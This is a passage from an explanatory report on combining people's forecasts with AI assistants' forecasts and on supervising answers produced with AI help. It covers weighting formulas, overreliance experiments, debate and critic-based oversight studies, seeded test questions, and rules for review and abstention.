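Spiro also tested whether Metaculus crowds moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On 179 questions open at the time, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first from February 2023 onwards. Crowds moved towards the models, but both were moving towards the eventual outcomes. After accounting for this, crowds moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, which could be chance (p = 0.36).

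The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. It makes a large effect unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval ends at 7.3%, far below the weights of 41% to 55% in the city manager experiment. But the result is weak evidence about crowds in 2026. Few forecasters may have been using ChatGPT at the time, about two months after its release, and the test used later models, which may have given different forecasts. Metaculus also uses a median, which a minority of people copying an AI would barely move.

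Models may also share people's errors because they learned from what people wrote. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd tended to overestimate on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Shared errors would make an assistant less useful as a second opinion. However, the comparison covers only five topics, and the later change to −0.28 could easily be due to chance.

### Letting models discuss a question

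Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning. Models in groups of three each answered 202 Metaculus questions, saw all three forecasts and explanations, and then revised their own forecasts. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model.

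The researchers scored each group's median by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Identical models, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
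| Identical models, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The significant improvement is small, like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8% on every question. It would also miss the usual significance threshold after correcting for four tests. The contrast between groups of different models and groups of identical models is more convincing. When all models had the same information, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, about two and a half times the standard error by a rough calculation. Copies of one model probably have little to correct in each other's reasoning.

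### Showing people several AI advisers

A person who sees three AIs agree may treat them as three independent sources. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to such agreement. Its 348 participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

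Having three advisers instead of one raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task, but made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that near-even splits among five advisers confused people. Correlated errors are another likely reason. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the advisers were all programs trained on the same 500 cases, so the extra two probably added less than six percentage points.

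People were much more willing to follow advice when the advisers agreed, even if the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where people's first answers differed from the majority answer of three advisers.

| Task | Kept a right answer: advisers unanimous / split | Switched to a right answer: advisers unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
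| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

Following a unanimous panel more often is sensible, because such panels were right more often. But people can't tell from agreement alone whether the advisers reached the same answer independently or made the same mistake. With five advisers, one dissenter reduced the share of people who switched to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. Dissent helped people keep right answers, but it also made them less willing to correct wrong ones.

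### Combining people's own answers with a model's

People and models can contribute separate answers if people respond before seeing any AI output. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five AI models. The physicians had diagnosed 2,133 written cases on an online platform. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were all from 2024 or earlier.

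Each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A diagnosis earned the full weight of the model or physician who gave it if it came first on their list, half if it came second, a third if it came third, and so on.

Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.5 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, while a model with a weight of 0.7 lists them in the reverse order. Pneumonia scores 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.95, and the clot scores 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. If a second physician, also with a weight of 0.5, lists only the clot, its score rises to 1.35 and it overtakes pneumonia.

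Combinations of physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, groups of physicians or groups of models. Adding even one physician could improve the combined answer of all five models, although that answer alone was more accurate than 85% of physicians. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases and in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed, depending on the model. This suggests that physicians and models found some of the same cases hard, but their errors differed enough to make combining their answers worthwhile. With newer models, physicians may have fewer errors to correct.

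Combining answers doesn't always beat using the best source alone. In the Kickstarter experiment, Csaszar and colleagues also combined the top three models, all the models, and all the models and people together. Each combination did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. But combining models can protect people from relying on a weak one. In the medical study, groups of models did much better than the worst model, and they usually did about as well as the best model or better.

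A simple formula may also combine forecasts better than a person or model that has seen them. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast made them 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and AI forecasts was even more accurate. In one set of rounds in the city manager experiment, the average of two AI recommendations missed by 25.0, while people who had seen both missed by 30.3.

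In other rounds of that experiment, the researchers used the known answers to make the two recommendations wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average of the two was exactly right. People still missed by 24.9. They kept some weight on their first forecasts and didn't necessarily weigh the two recommendations equally.

### When can someone be sure that an AI will help?

Even a perfectly rational person may not know whether an AI's forecasts will improve their own. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied when a person can be certain that giving the AI some weight will improve their forecasts on average. The person in their analysis knows their own accuracy and how often the AI agrees with them, but not exactly how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder count any improvement on the person alone as "complementarity",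 so the combination may still be less accurate than the AI alone.

In their basic model, an improvement is guaranteed if

γ < δ × h.

Here δ is the lowest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, γ is the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's errors, and h is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.4 and h is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2 to guarantee an improvement. When the errors are unrelated or tend to be opposite, γ is zero or negative, so any AI that is reliably informative will help. When people and the AI share more errors, the AI must be more informative, or the person less accurate, for an improvement to be guaranteed.

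The guaranteed improvement is (δh − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's forecasts. If γ is 0.1 and that variance is 0.5, the mean squared error falls by at least 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02.

Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with those of human experts on 181 ForecastBench questions. The model's errors and the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.963, and adding GPT-5's forecasts to recalibrated human ones left the mean squared error at 0.154. Telling the model to take the opposite direction from typical forecasters lowered the correlation to 0.498, but the mean squared error of the combined forecasts fell only to 0.153.

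These ForecastBench figures are hard to trust. Before recalibration, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, although answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Telling GPT-5 to oppose typical forecasters also cut its error by more than half, to 0.216. One possible explanation is that some outcomes were recorded the wrong way round, which would make both people and GPT-5 appear badly wrong on those questions and push the correlation towards 1. The mathematical result doesn't depend on these data.

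The same paper's test on 43 social science experiments is more plausible. People and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each experiment's effect, and their errors had a correlation of 0.216. Combining the forecasts lowered the mean squared error by about 3%. With the instruction to be contrarian, the correlation became −0.338 and the reduction grew to about 6%. That was the only one of 12 tests of different instructions in which the correlation became negative.

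### Record forecasts before people see the assistant

Suppose five people forecast whether a strike will end by Friday. Their own forecasts are 20%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which average 40%. They then see an assistant's forecast of 70% and each give it a weight of 0.55. Their final forecasts are 47.5%, 52%, 52%, 56.5% and 74.5%, which average 56.5%.

Someone who sees only the final forecasts can't tell whether several people had separate reasons to expect an end to the strike or had all moved towards the same assistant. To work out the average of people's own forecasts, they would need to know how much weight people gave the assistant's. If the weight was 0.55, people's own average was (56.5 − 0.55 × 70)/0.45 = 40%. If it was 0.41, their own average was about 47%.

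Asking for a first forecast takes extra time, and people may then cling to it. Clinging matters less when the organiser combines the first forecasts, since later revisions don't affect them. An organiser who is short of time could instead have a few randomly chosen people forecast without the assistant.

### Count the assistant once

The organiser can treat the assistant as a sixth forecaster. The average becomes (20 + 30 + 30 + 40 + 80 + 70)/6 = 45%, and the assistant's weight falls from 55% to 17%. If people used several assistants with highly correlated errors, the organiser could average the assistants' forecasts and count the result as one forecast.

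Counting the same assistant's input several times does more harm when the combining method makes the forecast more extreme than the average. Forecasters sometimes make combined forecasts more extreme deliberately, because several people with different evidence can together justify more confidence than any of them alone. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes research showing that the right adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

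Suppose three people start at even odds on the strike ending. Each has separate evidence that justifies odds of 1.5 to 1, and all three see the same evidence from an assistant, which justifies 3 to 1. Each person correctly multiplies these odds and reaches 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Multiplying the three people's odds together gives 91 to 1, or 98.9%, because this counts the assistant's evidence three times. Counting it once gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3, or about 10 to 1, which is 91%. The confidence-weighted vote in the 2022 experiment also multiplied probabilities from people who had used the same assistant, which may help explain why so many of its wrong answers carried maximum confidence.

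### Choose weights on past questions

A weight of one sixth is too low if the assistant is much more accurate than the people, as the best AI systems now may be given their near tie with professionals. Past questions can show how much weight it deserves. Let A be the mean squared error of people's own average, B the assistant's mean squared error and C the average product of their errors. If the assistant's weight is w, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

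(1 − w)²A + w²B + 2w(1 − w)C,

which is lowest when

w = (A − C) / (A + B − 2C).

Suppose A is 0.16, B is 0.14 and C is 0.12. The best weight for the assistant is 0.04/0.06, or two thirds, so the combined forecast for the strike is 40/3 + 2 × 70/3 = 60%. On the past questions, this weight would have given a Brier score of 0.133, compared with 0.140 for the assistant alone and 0.160 for people alone. Equal weights would have scored 0.135, so most of the benefit comes from combining the forecasts rather than from finding the best weight.

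People's forecasts should get no weight once C is at least as large as B. For example, if the assistant improves until B is 0.10 and C is 0.11, adding people's average makes its forecast worse. Chance adds the same amount to A, B and C, so it cancels out of this formula, although it does distort an error correlation.

The past questions need to resemble the new ones. Byun and Wilder fitted weights on some topics and tested them on others. For experiments about attitudes to immigration, weights from other topics gave about six times the error of weights fitted to that topic. They also did much worse for experiments about race and ethnicity, but did as well or better for some other topics. Past scores must also come from forecasts people made before seeing the assistant, or A and C will already include its influence.

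### Compare the median, the mean and weighted pools

The strike example gives seven possible combined forecasts.

| Method | Forecast | Brier score if the strike ends | Brier score if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of people's own forecasts | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Mean of people's own forecasts | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median after advice | 52% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Mean after advice | 56.5% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
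| Median, assistant counted once | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Mean, assistant counted once | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weighted pool, two thirds on the assistant | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The median limits the influence of the person who said 80%, which helps if that forecast was a mistake but loses information if the person knew something the others didn't. The median doesn't protect against the assistant's error when everyone follows its advice. If all five people give the assistant a weight of 0.55, raising its forecast by 20 points raises both the median and the mean by 11 points.

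One strike can't show which method is best, because the result depends mainly on whether the strike ends. The organiser needs to choose the weights using some past questions, then score all the methods on the same set of other past questions. More flexible methods can do well with enough data. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* cites work by Douven in which methods that learned how to combine 15 models' forecasts beat both the individual models and standard formulas.

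Small differences between methods take many questions to detect. In the example, the weighted pool scored 0.007 better than the assistant alone. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the organiser would need about 800 questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. With only a few dozen past questions, weighting the assistant and people's own average equally is safer than estimating the weights, unless the assistant has been far more accurate than the people.

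## Supervising answers that an assistant helped produce

Good weights reduce the average error of combined forecasts, but someone who has to act on individual answers also needs to know which ones are wrong. Suppose an organisation's staff produced 1,000 answers with an assistant's help, and its experts have time to review only 300. Reviewing the least confident answers could miss many of the errors, because in the 2022 exam experiment most of the group vote's wrong answers had the maximum confidence.

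An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for checking or deciding answers that an assistant helped produce. It can change how people reach their answers or direct experts to the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Requiring a first answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether making people think first reduces their reliance on bad advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table combines the last three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing.

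| Measure | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 points but barely changed overall accuracy. By the accounting identity, accuracy on the meals the AI got right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, so people also rejected more good suggestions. On the meals the AI got wrong, people in the forcing conditions still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so answering first may have worked no better than a simple delay.

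Later experiments give little reason to expect more from answering first. It didn't reliably improve accuracy in the alien-medicine puzzles either. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, all the participants answered first and still did worse than the model alone. No group skipped that step, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

The better reason to ask for a first answer is that the supervisor can later use it to choose which answers to review.

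### Checkable quotations and a second assistant

A supervisor can also require the assistant to support each answer with a quotation, and have a program confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. Blanchard and colleagues report that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers more consistently than general warnings did. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

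Quotations can help even when people have little time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a long story to choose between two answers. Some also saw short quotations that a writer had picked to support each answer, and could click on one to go to that place in the story. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had found it the most plausible alternative. Quotations raised accuracy on these questions from 68.0% to 73.3%.

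Asking people to do their own research is a weaker safeguard. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Another option is to have a second assistant look for faults in the first one's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI models in every role. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic argued that the solution was right or wrong, and a weaker model judged it. In three of the five model pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more right ones. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

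With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. So a supervisor could first test whether the critic detects errors better than the people it is meant to help. These results come from model judges, and people may respond differently. A second assistant will also miss many of the errors it shares with the first.

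### Why debate failed in 2022 and later helped

In a debate, two people or models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's false claims. In the 90-second experiment, Parrish and colleagues showed some judges a written argument for each answer as well as the quotations. These judges scored slightly lower than those who saw only the quotations.

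The arguments may have failed to help because they didn't respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgement in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but the arguments still didn't help.

Later experiments hid the story from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used mostly student debaters, who could read the story and reveal short quotations from it. Judges had no fixed time limit but lost points for each extra round they requested. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and limited each transcript to 900 words. In both experiments, software marked the genuine quotations.

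Two later experiments tested judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19; half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and about half of their judges started with a false belief about the topic.

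The table shows how often human judges were right. A "single adviser" argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, while the judge asked questions.

| Experiment | Judges could read | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 90 seconds | Story and quotations | 71.7% | 73.3% (no arguments) |
| Parrish and colleagues, five minutes | Story and quotations | 72.2% | 74.8% (no arguments) |
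| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Arguments and quotations | 84% | 74% (single adviser) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Arguments and quotations | 78% | 80% (single adviser) |
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | 88% | 78% (single adviser), 60% (no help) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | 70.1% | 60.0% (single adviser) |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments | 57.6% | 48.8% (single adviser) |

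Hiding the story probably explains much of the change. The judges in 2022 could search the story themselves and already had the most useful quotations, so the arguments could add little. When judges can't see the story, everything they learn about it comes from the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a similar pattern with model judges. The judges did better with debate than without help when only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

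Extra rounds of argument are a less likely explanation, because counter-arguments didn't help in 2022 and further replies made no difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. The debaters' skill seems to matter more. GPT-4 offered less than half as much new quoted evidence per round as the human debaters and gave judges no advantage over a single adviser. Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most persuasive.

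The baseline for debate also changed, from reading the story and quotations without arguments in the 2022 studies to an adviser who was wrong half the time in most of the later ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. But ordinary assistants are usually right far more than half the time.

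In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, judges would have done better with an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time than they did with the debate. They might also have trusted such an adviser more.

Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this, with a model that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance and neither group beat the model. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they made people's probabilities less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.376 instead of 0.329.

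The 2026 result is also weaker than it looks. Judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. But they started below 50%, so even switching answers at random would have raised their score. Random switching would not have helped the judges with a single adviser, who started at 51.3%. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

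Debate is also slow. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so judging all 1,000 of the organisation's answers this way would take more than 180 hours. Debate makes more sense if saved for disputed answers where the judge can't easily read the source.

### Measuring a judge with seeded questions

To find out how much someone relies on an assistant's mistakes, a supervisor can mix questions with known answers into their work and plant wrong advice on some of them. If the person follows the assistant on 24 of 40 planted errors, their overreliance is 24/40, or 60%. The standard error is

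√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077,

and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 45% to 75%. This is enough to show that the person misses many errors, but not to rank them against a colleague who followed 20 of the 40. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 370 planted errors.

The supervisor also needs seeded questions with correct advice, because someone who rejected all advice would score zero on overreliance. With 40 questions of each kind and six minutes per question, the test takes a full working day.

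Recording the person's first answers makes the result more informative. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, a measure of how often people change their first answer to the AI's. If the person had already chosen the assistant's wrong answer on ten of the 24 questions, the advice can have misled them on only the other 14.

Planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones. In the 90-second experiment, Parrish and colleagues made about a tenth of the tasks easy, for example by pairing the wrong answer with an argument about a different question. The typical participant got 89% of these right, far above the scores on real questions. Easy questions can identify people who aren't paying attention, but not people who can recognise a plausible mistake. The assistant's own past errors would make better test questions.

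Telling people the right answers afterwards may also improve their judgement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got this feedback adjusted how much they relied on a model to match its accuracy over a few questions. In everyday work, the right answer may not be known for months, if ever, so seeded questions may be the supervisor's best chance to give feedback.

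### Choosing which answers to review

The following figures for the organisation's 1,000 answers are invented. Each question has two options. Staff answer, see the assistant's answer, and then make a final choice. Their first answers and the assistant's answers are each right 80% of the time.

| First answer | Assistant's answer | Questions | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 650 | 0 |
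| Wrong | Right | 150 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 160 |

The assistant is wrong on 200 questions, and staff give its answer on 120 of them, an overreliance rate of 60%. They also keep 40 of their own wrong answers even though the assistant gave them the correct one.

If the experts correct every error they see, they will fix about 48 errors (16% of 300) by reviewing 300 answers at random, leaving 112. They will fix 40 + 70 = 110 errors by instead reviewing the 300 questions on which the first answer and the assistant disagreed, leaving 50.

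The method misses those last 50 errors because the person and the assistant chose the same wrong option, so there was no disagreement to flag. It works less well the more often they make the same mistakes. If they were both wrong on 100 questions instead of 50, with the same accuracy as before, they would disagree on only 200. Reviewing all 200 would leave 100 errors, and using the other 100 reviews on random answers would find only about 12 of those.

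The comparison has to use the answers staff gave before they saw the assistant's. Comparing their final answers instead would flag only 120 questions, containing 40 errors, because people who had adopted the assistant's mistakes would now agree with it. If experts will settle every disagreement, staff don't need to see the assistant's answers. Hiding them would leave the same 50 errors and save the time staff spend reconsidering.

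The organisation could also move some of the 300 reviews, say 50, to a random sample of answers on which the person and the assistant agreed. This would leave about 65 errors instead of 50, but it would give the supervisor a rough estimate of how many errors the two share, which reviewing only disagreements can't provide.

Confidence can be a useful second flag if the supervisor has checked it against known answers. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 65% of the judgements after a debate had a confidence of at least 75%, and 94% of these were right. By a rough calculation, the other 35% contained about two thirds of the errors. Confidence was less reliable in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where a quarter of the judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were wrong.

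### When to override the assistant and when to withhold an answer

Experts can't settle every disagreement, so the organisation needs a rule for the rest. Letting people override the assistant whenever they like can lower accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right 75% of the time. People rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. By the paper's formula, their accuracy would have been about 64%, 11 points lower than if they had always followed the advice. Presenting the advice in more detail changed how often people followed it but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

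On questions with two options, overriding the assistant improves accuracy if people are right in more than half of their overrides. In the invented example, staff overrode the assistant 120 times and were right 80 times, which raised accuracy from the assistant's 80% to 84%, so the organisation should let them continue. A short record can't show whether someone is above the 50% threshold, though. Someone who was right in 12 of 20 overrides has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 81% for their true success rate, which includes 50%.

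If people's overrides have usually been wrong, it is better to use the assistant's answer unaltered, unless someone is legally or ethically required to make the decision personally. People could still override it when they have specific evidence the assistant lacked, such as a passage it hadn't read or a recent event. The supervisor can score these overrides separately to see whether the exception is justified. Experts should also check a random sample of the unaltered answers, because the assistant may become less accurate when the questions change.

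Sometimes it is better to give no answer. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and withholding gains nothing, an answer with probability q of being right is worth giving only when

q > L / (G + L).

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 75%.

In the five-minute reading experiment, Parrish and colleagues first used a scoring rule that made it best for judges to decline to answer when they were less than 60% confident, and later raised the threshold to 75%. Among judges who saw no arguments, wrong answers then fell from 17.5% to 13.7% of the total, but right answers fell from 74.8% to 66.7%. The judges lost about two right answers for every wrong one they avoided, so the stricter rule was worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer was more than about twice the benefit of a right one.

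If the organisation had no experts, it could withhold the 300 answers for which the first answer differed from the assistant's. The remaining 700 would be 93% right. Withholding the 300 would remove 190 right answers and 110 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The supervisor should set this rule in advance rather than rely on staff to hold back doubtful answers. In the film-quiz experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult the AI rarely declined to answer, even when a wrong answer cost them money.
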